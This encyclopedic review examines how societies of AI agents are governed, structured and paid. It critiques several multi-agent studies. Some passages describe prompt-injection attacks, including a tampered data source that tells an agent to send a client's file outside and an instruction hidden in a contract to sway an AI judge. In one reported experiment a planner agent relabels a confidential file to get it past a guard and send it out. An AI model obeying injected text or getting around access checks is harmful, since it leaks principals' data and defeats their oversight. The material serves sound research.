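# Governance, Social Structure and Economics of Societies of AI Agents

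## What a society of AI agents is, and the questions it raises

A society of AI agents is a group of agents that affect one another's work and communicate mainly in natural language. Here, an agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools (a web browser, a code editor, a payment account) and exchanging messages. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, define an agent more broadly, as any process that uses observations and resources to choose actions in pursuit of goals, which includes people. Their account of a multi-agent system helps to identify a society: the members have partly independent information, objectives or permissions, and the result depends on how they coordinate. Ten copies of a model that each translate one chapter of a book are a society if they argue over a common glossary, but not if they never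 see one another's pages.

Societies of AI agents have to settle disagreements and pay for services, so researchers who study them draw on economics and political theory as well as computer science.

### One report, five agents

Suppose an energy consultancy wants a report on electricity prices in four countries. It sets up four AI agents: a planner to split up the job, a worker to collect the figures, a second worker to write the text, and a reviewer to check the draft. The figures for one country are behind a paywall, so the first worker pays a data company's agent four dollars to supply them.

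The consultancy's four agents act on its behalf, which makes it their principal. The outside agent's principal is the data company. The planner is a coordinator, meaning that it assigns work to other agents and combines their results. Commercial products already use coordinators. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how a lead agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, assigns subtasks to sub-agents and combines what they return.

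Now suppose the outside agent's prices include tax, but the figures for the other three countries don't. The reviewer flags the country that doesn't match. With a deadline close, the planner sends the report to the client anyway.

Here the planner overruled the reviewer. Whether it can do so depends on the governance structure, which is the set of rules for who proposes, reviews, decides and executes. A different structure might give the reviewer a veto or have all four agents vote.

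A separate question is who is responsible for the error. The client will complain to the consultancy, where no person saw the figures. The consultancy may in turn complain to the data company, whose agent can point out that the worker's message asked only for "prices". A delegation chain is the sequence from a principal through one or more agents to the agent that acts. Here it ran from the consultancy to the planner to the worker to the outside agent. The law on how to divide blame along such a chain is unsettled.

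Another question is who pays whom. A worker chose to spend four dollars from the consultancy's account. No money moved within the team, so the reviewer, which was right, earned the same as the planner, which was wrong. The consultancy could change pay and decision-making power separately, for example by using internal credits to pay agents differently or by giving the reviewer a veto.

### What natural language changes

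Conventional programs exchange messages in a fixed format, and a programmer has to write an interface for each new partner. The worker in the example needed no interface because it described what it wanted in plain language, and the data company's agent could respond. The consultancy could replace the reviewer with another developer's model, or with a person, and keep the same instructions. A manager can also read the exchange afterwards. Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues claimed both advantages in 2023, when they proposed societies of models that talk in plain language. Readable messages do not guarantee that users can follow the whole process, however. In its framework for trustworthy agents, Anthropic warns that sub-agents make a workflow harder for users to understand and to steer while it runs.

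The drawback is ambiguity. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI coding teams, includes a test in which each agent handled one step of an eight-step calculation. Every run failed over a rounding convention that affected two agents' steps but that neither agent was responsible for. The agents discussed it each time and never settled it, so more conversation would probably not have helped. The study's remedy is to give every interface between agents an owner. The tax error in the electricity report was a similar mistake, which a fixed data format with a field for tax would have prevented.

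Using plain language also makes agents vulnerable to attack. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words it should obey. An attacker can therefore put a command in a web page, an invoice or a message, and the model may follow it. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection in 2022. In the example, someone who tampered with the data company's tables could add an instruction to send the client's file to an outside address. The worker might comply, and it might also copy the instruction into its message to the planner, which probably has wider permissions.

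Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one agent private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication together, a combination that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". Dividing the work among several agents can help, because the agent that reads outside material doesn't need access to private data. But this protects the data only if the other agents treat that agent's messages as information and not as instructions.

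### Incentives, rules and shared resources

Each link of a delegation chain is subject to what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party acts for another, knows more about its own conduct than the other can observe, and may want something different. An employer can tie pay to results, but no contract covers every circumstance. In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the contract to the reward that a developer specifies when training a model. Both are unavoidably incomplete, and the developer cannot be sure what the trained agent is optimising.

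Teams can also give their members a reason to shirk. Suppose four members share the value of their joint output equally, and one of them can raise that value by 10 through effort that costs that member 4. The team as a whole would gain 6, but the member would receive only a quarter of the increase, or 2.5, and so does better to shirk. Hadfield and Koh point out that a designer might remove this motive from AI agents, which need not dislike work. But they add that opaque AI systems may be harder to supervise than human colleagues and may find ways of cheating that people cannot detect.

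Mechanism design starts from a desired result and works back to rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Suppose the consultancy invites bids from several data agents and does not know their costs. If it pays the winner its own bid, every agent has a reason to bid above its cost. If the lowest bidder instead receives the second-lowest bid, that reason disappears. An agent with a cost of 3 that faces a rival bid of 5 wins by bidding 3 and receives 5. Bidding 4 would bring the same 5, and bidding 6 would lose the job. Bidding below 3 could win the agent additional jobs, but only at a loss. Bidding its true cost is therefore never worse for an agent than any other bid, whatever its rivals do.

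That argument fails if the rival agrees beforehand to bid 9. Hyland and colleagues list collusion among the known problems with such schemes, along with the Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. Sybil attacks are an obvious danger to any vote among agents that anyone can copy. It is also unclear how well language models fit the theory's assumption that participants have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models chose much as expected-utility maximisers would, and other work that disputes whether their preferences are stable.

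Rules need an institution to keep them in force. An institution is a lasting set of rules, with roles, monitoring and consequences, that is separate from any one agent. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) adds that an institution tracks who may do what and specifies what happens after it intervenes.

The best-known evidence that people can build such institutions for themselves comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied pastures, irrigation channels and other shared resources. In theory, users would ruin these resources, because each user keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the loss. The usual remedies were private ownership or state control, but her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed without either, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance,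 a household could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter.

Ostrom drew eight principles from the arrangements that lasted. Clear boundaries define who may use the resource, the rules fit local conditions, and the people bound by the rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the users. Sanctions are graduated, starting light and growing with repeated or serious offences. Members have an easy way to settle disputes, outside authorities respect the group's right to organise itself, and larger systems are built in nested layers. A light first penalty makes sense where many breaches are mistakes, because it shows that somebody is watching and keeps the offender in the group.

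Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that the same dilemma arises wherever agents draw on finite computing power, public databases or open-source code, and that well-behaved individual agents do not by themselves make a cooperative society. The paper offers a position and a research agenda more than a result. The analogy with Törbel is also imperfect, because the villagers knew each other and expected to meet again, while an agent that starts afresh with every task has no neighbours and no memory of its last fine. Graduated sanctions would therefore need a record that follows the agent from task to task. Hadfield and Koh note that the identity and registration systems this would require do not yet exist for AI agents.

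### Blocking an act or punishing it

Suppose the first worker may spend at most twenty dollars. Regimentation makes the forbidden act impossible, so the payment software would refuse any charge that takes the total past twenty dollars. Enforcement leaves the act possible, but somebody detects and penalises it. For example, the software could let the charge through, and an auditor who reads the ledger later could deduct a fine from the worker's next allowance.

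The cap works without anyone monitoring the worker, but it also blocks the twenty-one-dollar purchase that would have saved the report. The fine allows that purchase, but it works only if overspending is detected often enough. If overspending is worth 6 to the worker, the fine is 10 and the auditor catches half of all cases, the expected penalty is 5, so the worker still gains by overspending. A fine of any size also has no deterrent effect on an agent whose choices don't respond to it.

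A rule written into an agent's instructions is neither of the two, since nothing happens when the agent ignores it. Abdullah X compared written rules with software guards in a simulated workflow. A planning agent held a confidential file belonging to an organisation, Alpha. It could use a specialist inside Alpha or a more rewarding one at another organisation, Beta, but it was allowed to send the file to Beta only after approval or an authorised clean-up. The experiment made Alpha's specialist less and less attractive, and ran 384 episodes under each set of rules with models from four families.

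| What governed the planner | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 |

The label-checking guard failed 22 times, always in scenarios where the planner could change the file's label through an ordinary transformation and then send the file out. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of these failures. The guard that checked the original permission blocked forbidden attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of those the planner went on to finish the job properly. Regimentation is therefore only as reliable as the record it uses. The detailed written rule had a perfect score, but only the planner made choices in these episodes, and it chose from a fixed menu of actions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how written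 rules would work in a group whose members argue and bargain.

Computer scientists worked on these ideas long before language models. In 1995 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws, constraints that a designer sets in advance so that agents avoid conflicts but otherwise remain free. A rule that all warehouse robots keep to the right would be a social law. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the research that followed. Researchers in normative multi-agent systems treated norms as explicit objects that software could represent and reason about, and studied how to get agents to comply. Electronic institutions separated the rules of an interaction (roles, stages and permitted messages) from the agents' inner workings, so that agents built by outsiders could take part. By 2004 a system named AMELI could run such institutions as live services.

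Monitoring remained the bottleneck, because a monitor often sees only part of what agents do. Agents that communicate in plain language are even harder to monitor, because nobody can list every admissible message, as the designer of an electronic institution could.

### How far groups of agents are in use

The clearest evidence comes from programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) analysed usage of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, and found that more than 10% of users manage three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI employs or paid all the paper's authors. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that, over thirty days, 84% of Claude Code users ran at most two agents at once, while 4.7% ran four or more at some point. However, agents that one person runs side by side may have nothing to do with each other, and Jellyfish's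 data do not show the sub-agents that a session starts internally.

In the benchmark runs of *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), three coding agents created on average about 16 sub-agents per task on the easiest tasks and 68 on the hardest. These groups are mostly closed. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that production systems coordinate sub-agents inside their own software rather than through the standard protocols. It advises developers to use a single agent until they can identify work that clearly benefits from running in parallel.

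Figures for business in general are less reliable. The advisory firm KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of US organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion for *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), and 18% said they orchestrate several agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier. In September 2026 KPMG reported that 25% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, up from 6% in the two quarters before. The same web page describes that 25% as having "deployed" them, which is a stronger claim. A fourfold rise in one quarter is somewhat suspect, especially in such a loosely defined category.

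Large companies are also far from typical in their use of AI. In McKinsey's global survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations said their organisations were scaling agents of any kind, compared with 22% of those from smaller ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses US Census Bureau data, found that only 18% of American firms used any AI in a business function around the turn of the year.

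People still start and supervise most of this work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, by Anthropic's internal figures, agents worked more hours than staff from March 2026, but interactive agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Economists at Ramp, a corporate-card company, looked for unsupervised agents in weekend usage, reasoning that such agents would not rest at weekends. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly AI usage among Ramp's business customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card purchases. The test is indirect and covers one company's customers. None of these figures distinguishes groups of agents that serve a single principal from dealings between organisations, such as the worker's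 purchase from the data company.

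## Monarchy and democracy in the first language-model societies

In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) built several societies of language models and compared monarchies, in which one agent made the final decision, with democracies, in which the members voted. Monarchies did better at answering questions about pictures, and democracies did slightly better at finding moments in videos. The researchers also sketched an economy in which agents would trade and could go bankrupt, but did not build it.

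### From mindless parts to models that talk

The paper's title refers to *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He explained intelligence as the joint work of many simple, mindless parts, which he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, one agent adds a block by calling on others that find it, grasp it and put it in place. A language model is far more capable than any of these agents, but the 2023 paper took from Minsky the idea that a well-organised group can do what none of its members can.

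The paper's other main influence was the earlier work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who conceived the project. Around 1990 he and others trained pairs of neural networks, in which one chose actions and the other predicted their consequences. The first network could try out a plan before acting on it, but the two could exchange information only in a fixed way. In 2015 Schmidhuber proposed that one network learn to query another by sending it sequences of numbers and interpreting the replies. He argued that learning which queries to send might be much easier than learning the whole task from scratch.

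By 2023 language models could query one another in English without being trained together. Zhuge and colleagues called such an exchange, usually over several rounds, a "mindstorm". They asked which tasks would suit a "king" that queries its subordinates and decides alone, and which would suit a group that votes on its members' proposals.

### Questions about pictures

The picture test used A-OKVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about photographs that require outside knowledge to answer. One example pairs a photograph of an airliner on a runway with a question about the century in which people invented such things.

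The society had five members. The organiser and the leader were copies of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model that could not see images. The other three, BLIP2, OFA and mPLUG, were vision models that could look at the photograph and answer in short phrases. They worked in four stages:

1. Each vision model described the photograph.
2. The organiser read the question, the four options and the descriptions, and wrote a sub-question. All three vision models answered it, and the organiser used their answers to write the next one. This went on for ten rounds.
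3. The organiser summarised the conversation in a few sentences.
4. The leader read the summary, the question and the options, and picked an answer.

In the airliner example, the organiser asked, as one of its sub-questions, for the year of the first powered, controlled flight. One vision model answered "1903" and another "By the first mate". The organiser left the second answer out of its summary, and the leader chose the twentieth century.

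This monarchy answered 67.42% of about 1,100 questions correctly. The best individual model in the comparison, GPV-2, scored 60.3%, even though it had been trained further on examples from the same question collection, A-OKVQA, and the society had not. The paper's main text calls both figures test scores, but they are directly comparable because both come from the validation set, which developers use while they are still adjusting a system. *A-OKVQA* (2022), the paper that introduced the collection, reports only 53.7% for GPV-2 on the separate test set, and Zhuge and colleagues did not run their society on that set.

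GPV-2 was not a member of the society, so the members' own scores are a better baseline for measuring what the conversation added. Without seeing the photographs, text-davinci-003 scored 43.79%, about the same as BLIP2 (44.80%) and OFA (41.22%), which did see them. With a caption for each photograph, it scored 54.51%. The full society scored 55.78% after one round of questions, barely better than text-davinci-003 with captions. It scored 64.15% after three rounds and 66.20% after five, so most of the gain came from follow-up questions. A smaller society with OFA as its only vision model still beat GPV-2, scoring 62.11% after ten rounds.

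### Giving the vision models a vote

In the democratic version, the organiser still asked every question and wrote the summary. The team gave the vision models three rights, one at a time. All four versions ran for five rounds.

| Rights of the vision models | Who made the final choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (monarchy) | Leader | 66.20% |
| See one another's answers from the previous round | Leader | 64.23% |
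| Also revise their own answers at the end | Leader | 63.15% |
| Also vote on the final answer (democracy) | Vision models | 63.41% |

Zhuge and colleagues suspected that the democracy did worse because the vision models understood language poorly and now took part in the final decision. They added that stronger models in those roles, such as GPT-4, might change the result.

The table does not support the part about the final decision. The whole drop in score came before the vision models could vote, and the score rose slightly once they could. The last two rows are the fairest comparison of leader and voters, because they differ only in how the final choice was made. The voters scored 0.26 points higher, or about three questions, which is effectively a tie. They may also have had an advantage, since they could presumably look at the photograph again and the leader could not.

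Poor language skills could still explain the earlier drop, if small vision models were confused by the extra text. But sharing answers may also have made the models less independent. Suppose three models are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right about 65% of the time, but if two of them copy the third, the figure falls back to 60%. In the monarchy, the organiser received three separate readings of the photograph. Once the models could see one another's answers, a mistake could spread before the organiser could discard it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

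The overall gap is also modest, at about 31 questions out of 1,100, and the paper gives no margin of error. Whether chance could produce such a gap depends on how many questions only one version got right, which the paper doesn't report. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if there were 100 such questions, but hard to rule out if there were 300.

### Finding a moment in a video

The second comparison used Ego4D, a collection of videos recorded with head-mounted cameras. The agents had to find the moment in a video that answers a question, such as when the wearer took something out of a car. They worked from human-written descriptions of the videos.

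Four debaters and an editor, all copies of ChatGPT, took part. Each debater received a different part of the description and gave a first answer. It then read the other three answers, with a reminder that it could choose whether to trust them, and could change its own answer. In the monarchy, the editor read the debaters' summaries and ranked the possible moments. In the democracy, the debaters voted, and the number of votes determined the ranking.

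The democracy's first choice was right for 8.85% of the questions, and the monarchy's for 6.77%. Both did better than a single agent, which was barely better than picking a moment at random. Both were far behind DenoiseLoc, which was trained for this task on the videos themselves and scored 20.01%.

The democracy answered 17 of the 192 questions correctly, and the monarchy answered 13. Even if the voters were right on every question the editor got right, a four-to-nil split would happen by chance one time in eight. The democracy led when the team counted only the first choice in each list, but the monarchy did better when a list counted as correct if any of its first five entries was right.

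### Why the result may have reversed

Zhuge and colleagues suggested that the editor lost because its extra round of summarising could corrupt important information, whereas the debaters voted directly on what they had read and heard. Together with their account of the picture test, this makes it plausible that a leader helps only when its advantage in reasoning over the members outweighs the information lost in summarising. In the picture test, the leader was much better with language than the vision models. In the video test, the editor was the same model as the debaters, so it had no extra skill to make up for what the summaries left out.

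Under this rule, the leader would lose its advantage in the picture test if the vision models were as good with language as it was. The team did not test that. Two results are also too few to establish a rule, especially when one was a near-tie and the other may have been chance.

The two structures also gave agents different information. The editor saw none of the original description, while each voter had read a quarter of it. A fair test of voting would give the leader and the voters the same material and change only who decides. It would also keep the prompts as similar as possible, because the team found that their wording seriously affected performance. The team acknowledges that firm conclusions about social structures would require a more rigorous analysis, including different voting systems. Other researchers have since rebuilt seven historical governments as teams of agents.

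Neither experiment tested how a democracy copes when its members want different things. The paper notes that democratic societies are open to manipulation, and cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem shows that if a voting rule has no dictator and allows any of three or more options to win, some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting its preferences. For example, a debater that ranks moment A first and B second may do better to vote for B if B and C are tied for the lead. The debaters had no reason to do this because they were all trying to answer the same question, but agents that work for different principals might well have a reason.

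### The other societies

The team tried five more tasks, but did not compare monarchy with democracy on any of them. The largest society had 129 language agents, all copies of ChatGPT, and was meant to improve the instructions for an image generator. It had 26 "artists", each consisting of three agents with an assigned style, such as Cubism. Fifty critics, each assigned a profession, voted on the artists' proposals, and a collector counted the votes. The critics were not very diverse, since they were all the same model and the list of professions includes doctor, accountant and architect twice each. The team judged the resulting pictures from a few examples and called for a more systematic evaluation.

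The team used the same structure for image captions as in the picture monarchy. After ten rounds, the society's captions scored 20.6 for similarity to names and places in the news articles that the photographs came from, compared with 11.3 for BLIP2 alone. The added detail was sometimes wrong. For a photograph of an eruption in Iceland, BLIP2 wrote that "a volcano is a volcano that is a volcano", while the society described an eruption in Hawaii. No member was assigned to check the summary against the picture.

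The remaining three tasks provide weaker evidence:

- In 3D design, three critics each described one view of a model, and a leader rewrote the instructions. The average score fell from 30.3 to 29.1, which the paper counts as an improvement. However, it also says that the score measures how closely the model matches the request, in which case a lower score would be worse.
- In a simulated house, a "captain" steered a robot using reports from two other agents. In selected examples, it explored more of the house than random movement did.
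- In open-ended tasks, two agents with assigned roles wrote a working dice game. Another pair invented a bribery scandal about a fictional politician, complete with a made-up quotation from an analyst, which the paper presents as a warning about misuse.

### An economy on paper

In all of these experiments, the models did not change and no agent earned anything. The paper's proposed "economy of minds" concerns societies whose members learn from rewards. Such a society has to work out which members deserve credit for a success, including those who contributed much earlier.

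One answer is a bucket brigade, a rule under which each agent pays the one that acted before it. John Holland described the rule in 1985, and Schmidhuber adapted it for neural networks in 1989. Suppose a client pays 10 dollars to the agent that delivers a report. That agent pays 6 to the agent that collected the figures, and the collector pays 3 to the agent that planned the work. The planner earns money although it never deals with the client. If its plans are useless, the other agents have no reason to keep buying them.

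Zhuge and colleagues imagined replacing fixed payments like these with contracts in plain language. Each agent would start with some money and pay rent, taxes and other bills. An agent with 50 dollars, a rent of 5 dollars a day and no customers would go bankrupt after ten days and disappear from the society. Successful agents could create copies or variants of themselves and give them part of their wealth.

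Agents would also need to enforce their contracts. The paper proposes a legal authority, possibly a language model, to decide whether a contract is valid, for instance under EU law. A similar authority would settle disputes over who owes what. Other models could serve as police officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and the society could separate legislative, executive and judicial power. Later work on agent institutions has taken up this separation of powers.

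The paper's evidence that a model could serve as a judge is that one had passed a bar exam, but the exam doesn't test whether a judge can resist manipulation by the parties. An agent could, for example, hide an instruction to the judge in the contract, a form of prompt injection. In the paper, police and lawyers also sell their services, but it doesn't specify who would pay them. A police officer who depends on fees has a reason to favour whoever pays.

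Copying creates no new money, because the gift a copy receives comes out of the parent's own wealth. If the members also voted, however, a rich agent could gain votes by copying itself (a Sybil attack), at the cost of rent for each copy. The paper does not discuss this case.

Zhuge and colleagues expected that agent economies could eventually trade in human markets, after extensive trials with "fake money". They warned that economies built to maximise money might sometimes conflict with what people intend, and called for researchers to study them first in carefully designed sandboxes (closed test environments). Other researchers have since built a working agent economy based on auctions. The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Mindstorms in natural language-based societies of mind*, still lists economic principles among the questions to discuss, and the demonstrations are again tasks such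 as answering questions about pictures and writing captions.

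## Seven historical governments rebuilt as agent teams

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turned seven historical governments into teams of agents and gave them the same tasks. The best team changed with the model. A team modelled on Tang-dynasty China came first with one model and last of the seven with another. The study compared the seven structures and a single-agent baseline using three models and two benchmarks (standard task sets with a scoring scheme), whereas the 2023 comparison of monarchy and democracy had only two structures. However, each team attempted each benchmark only once, and the teams differ in more than their structure.

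### A government in five parts

Fei and colleagues specify every team with five items, which they write as G = (P, A, S, T, F):

- P is the pattern, the general route that work takes through the team.
- A is the set of agents. Each has a role, such as planner or executor, and a "soul prompt", a text that gives it a persona and limits on its behaviour.
- S is the ordered list of stages, each with an agent or group of agents to carry it out.
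- T is the transition rule. It takes the current stage and the decision made there, and gives the next stage. A "reject" at a review stage might lead back to planning, for example.
- F is a set of optional features, such as shared notes, or a monitor that watches every step and can issue warnings or force a decision.

One program runs all the teams. At each step it gives the current agent the task and its history, reads the agent's decision and looks up the next stage. It stops at the final stage or when the task reaches its step limit.

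There are four patterns. In a pipeline, each agent does one part of the work and hands the result to the next. A gated pipeline adds reviewers that can approve or reject the work. In a parallel cluster, a coordinator gives work to several agents at once, and the stage succeeds only if every required member succeeds. In the voting pattern, one agent makes a proposal and the others vote on it.

The Qin-Han empire, the Soviet party-state and the Mongol Empire became pipelines. Tang China and the US federal government became gated pipelines. Edo Japan, where the shogun left regional lords to run their own domains, became a parallel cluster, and Athens became a vote among seven citizens.

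In Tang China (618–907), the Secretariat drafted policy, the Chancellery reviewed the drafts, and six ministries carried them out. Suppose a user asks the agent version to find a free hour next week and draft an invitation to a colleague abroad. The Secretariat agent writes a plan but leaves out the time difference. The Chancellery agent rejects it, and the task returns to the Secretariat, which finds the rejection in the task's history and adds the missing step. The Chancellery approves the second plan, and the six ministry agents work on it in parallel. If the Secretariat and Chancellery cannot agree, an "imperial override" can bypass the Chancellery.

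### When reviews never end

Gate density is the number of review stages, or gates, divided by the total number of stages, including the final one. The Tang team has one gate in six stages, a density of 0.17. The US team has five in nine, or 0.56. The other five teams have no gates.

Review gates can stall work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan passes each review with probability 0.7. A single gate lets 70% of plans through the first time, while five gates in a row let through about 17% (0.7⁵). If a rejection ends the task, the other 83% produce nothing. If it sends the plan back to the first gate, every plan gets through eventually, but only after an average of about 16.5 reviews.

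This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing, which was far from true with the model Kimi K2.5. The Chancellery agent rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without an approval. With a pass rate of 0.7, 15 straight rejections would happen about once in 70 million tries. Either the planner could not meet the reviewer's standard, or no plan could. More attempts would not have helped in either case. The software has an optional loop guard that forces an approval after a set number of rejections. A limit of three would have ended these loops early, but it would also have sent the ministries a plan that the reviewer still considered bad.

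Fei and colleagues present gate density as a useful predictor of this danger, but their evidence is thin. Only two teams have gates, and the endless loops appeared in the one with the lower density. The US team could not loop because a rejection by any of its gates ended the task. With another model, MiniMax M2.5, the US team scored zero on 12 of 23 tasks, which the researchers attribute to its gates. Five independent, equally strict gates would stop that many tasks if each rejected only about 14% of plans. The consequence of a rejection therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of gates.

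### Results on everyday tasks

The first benchmark, PinchBench, has 23 tasks such as managing a calendar, drafting emails and summarising data. Partly finished tasks earn partial credit, so the scores below are average marks, not the share of tasks completed.

| Team | Pattern | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Qin-Han | Pipeline | 79.5% | 30.2% | 65.3% |
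| Soviet | Pipeline | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |
| Mongol | Pipeline | 59.3% | **67.3%** | 46.3% |
| Tang | Gated pipeline | **88.2%** | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| US federal | Gated pipeline | 43.0% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| Edo | Parallel cluster | 83.7% | 12.3% | **87.7%** |
| Athens | Vote | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |

With MiniMax, the Tang team earned full marks on 14 tasks and had no zeros, but with Gemini it scored zero on 15. The cause is unclear. Endless reviews cannot explain the zeros, since the team took 5.6 steps per task with Gemini and 5.9 with MiniMax. The need for all six ministries to succeed could be the cause, but Edo's team also works in parallel and had no zeros with Gemini.

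The study's headline figure is a gap of more than 57 points between the best and worst institutions using the same model. For MiniMax, that gap is between the Tang team and the single agent, which is not one of the seven institutions. Among the seven, the gap is 45 points with MiniMax, about 59 with Kimi and about 61 with Gemini.

### A suspiciously weak single agent

With MiniMax, all seven teams beat the single agent, which scored zero on 15 of 23 tasks. Fei and colleagues take this as evidence that one agent cannot handle complex work without a governance structure. But Kilo, the maker of PinchBench, lists much better single-agent results for the same models. Kimi K2.5 averages 72.1% over 39 runs, and MiniMax M2.5 averages 68.0% over 30 runs.

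Kilo's runs use an agent program called OpenClaw and may include a later version of the benchmark, so the figures are not directly comparable. The program that connects a model to its tools can change the model's score a lot. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested models on other tasks and found that changing only this program moved the scores of nine models by 5.0 to 9.5 points and the score of a tenth, Qwen, by 39.2. The gaps here are about 37 points for MiniMax and 50 for Kimi.

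Two other figures suggest that the baseline had a technical problem. *OpenClaw-Skill* (2026) reports an average of 31.8% on the 23-task benchmark for Qwen3-4B, a very small model working alone. That is slightly above MiniMax's baseline and ten points above Kimi's. Gemini's single agent also processed about 241,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, while MiniMax's processed 9,000 and Kimi's 4,000. An agent that reads files and searches the web normally uses far more than 4,000 tokens, so many of these runs probably stopped before the agents had done much work.

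If MiniMax can score 68% alone, the Tang team's advantage shrinks from 57 points to 20, and the Soviet, Mongol and US teams do worse than a single agent. If Kimi can score 72% alone, none of its seven teams improved on a single agent. Gemini's baseline looks more reliable, and a single Gemini agent beat five of the seven teams.

### What the teams cost

With MiniMax, the Tang team used about 92,000 tokens per task, ten times as many as the single agent. Edo's team used only 48,000 and scored 4.5 points lower, a trade-off many users would prefer. With Kimi, the Tang team's repeated reviews raised token use from 4,000 to 89,000, but it scored practically the same as the single agent. The US team used the most tokens with both MiniMax (123,000) and Gemini (410,000), and scored below average with both.

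However, a team does not always use more tokens than a single agent. With Gemini, Edo's team used slightly fewer and scored 24 points higher. This is the most convincing result for any team in the study, because neither extra computation nor an obviously broken baseline explains it.

Extra computation could account for much of the benefit for MiniMax. A single agent with 92,000 tokens could also check its work and redo the parts that failed. The study has no such baseline, so it cannot separate the effect of adding a second agent from that of checking the work again.

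### One run each

Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so a single run can score well by luck. In *OpenClaw-Skill*, a model's best run on the 23 tasks usually beat its average by 7 to 19 points. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw* recommends relying on a model's average rather than "a lucky peak". Every score in Fei and colleagues' table comes from one run, so the table has no averages.

With Gemini, the Edo team's 60-point lead over the Tang team is too large to be this kind of luck. With MiniMax, the Tang team's 4.5-point lead over the Edo team could easily be luck, and so could the Qin-Han team's 1.5-point lead over the single agent with Gemini.

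Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* lists several faults in the first version of the benchmark, which also had 23 tasks. At least one task was practically impossible, and grading could begin before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. It is unclear whether the grading fault affected these teams.

### Harder tasks, smaller differences

The second benchmark, ClaweBench, has 104 tasks with more steps. The differences between teams were much smaller there.

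| Model | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 45.0% | Qin-Han, 49.8% | US federal, 37.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3% | Soviet, 55.5% | Edo, 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | Qin-Han, 25.4% | US federal, 15.7% |

Kimi went from the weakest model to the strongest. Fei and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks test different abilities, and that on harder tasks the difficulty matters more than the structure. That may be right, but a technical fault in the Kimi runs on PinchBench would also explain the reversal and would fit Kilo's much higher figure.

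The study's most consistent result is also on this benchmark, where all three pipelines beat the single agent with all three models, by 1.7 to 8.2 points. These nine wins are not independent, because the three pipelines that used a given model were all compared with the same single run of the baseline. If that run scored low by chance, all three would look better than they are.

Fei and colleagues propose adding a layer of software that would choose or change a team's structure during the work, using signals such as how often reviewers approve. Their results show how hard that choice would be. If a developer had taken the team structure that won on PinchBench for each model and used it on ClaweBench, the Mongol team would have beaten a single Kimi agent by about 4 points. But the Tang team would have scored 0.1 points less than a single MiniMax agent, and the Edo team 3.3 points less than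 a single Gemini agent. The Qin-Han team, which did not win on PinchBench with any model, would have been a better choice in all three cases.

### Was structure the only difference?

Fei and colleagues state that they varied only the governance specification. That is true, but the specification covers much more than who reviews and who decides. It also sets the number of agents, from five to ten, and the number of stages, from five to nine, and it gives every agent a persona written for its particular government.

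The three pipelines provide a rough test of whether the flow of work determines the results, because work flows through them in the same way. With Kimi on PinchBench, they scored 67.3%, 30.2% and 8.7%, and the highest and lowest of these were also the best and worst scores among all seven teams. Length doesn't explain the gap either. The Mongol pipeline is the longest of the three and did best with Kimi, but it did worst with the other two models. The remaining possible explanations are the personas, the division of roles, technical faults and chance.

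Only the Qin-Han and Edo teams have a monitor, modeled on the officials who inspected the administration in both countries. They are also the only two teams that beat the single agent with Gemini on PinchBench, so Edo's success might come from parallel work, as the researchers believe, from the monitor, or from both.

The voters in the Athens team have political leanings such as "fiscal conservative", "security realist" and "civil libertarian", which seem irrelevant to a decision about a calendar entry. The team's middling scores may therefore come from these personas rather than from voting.

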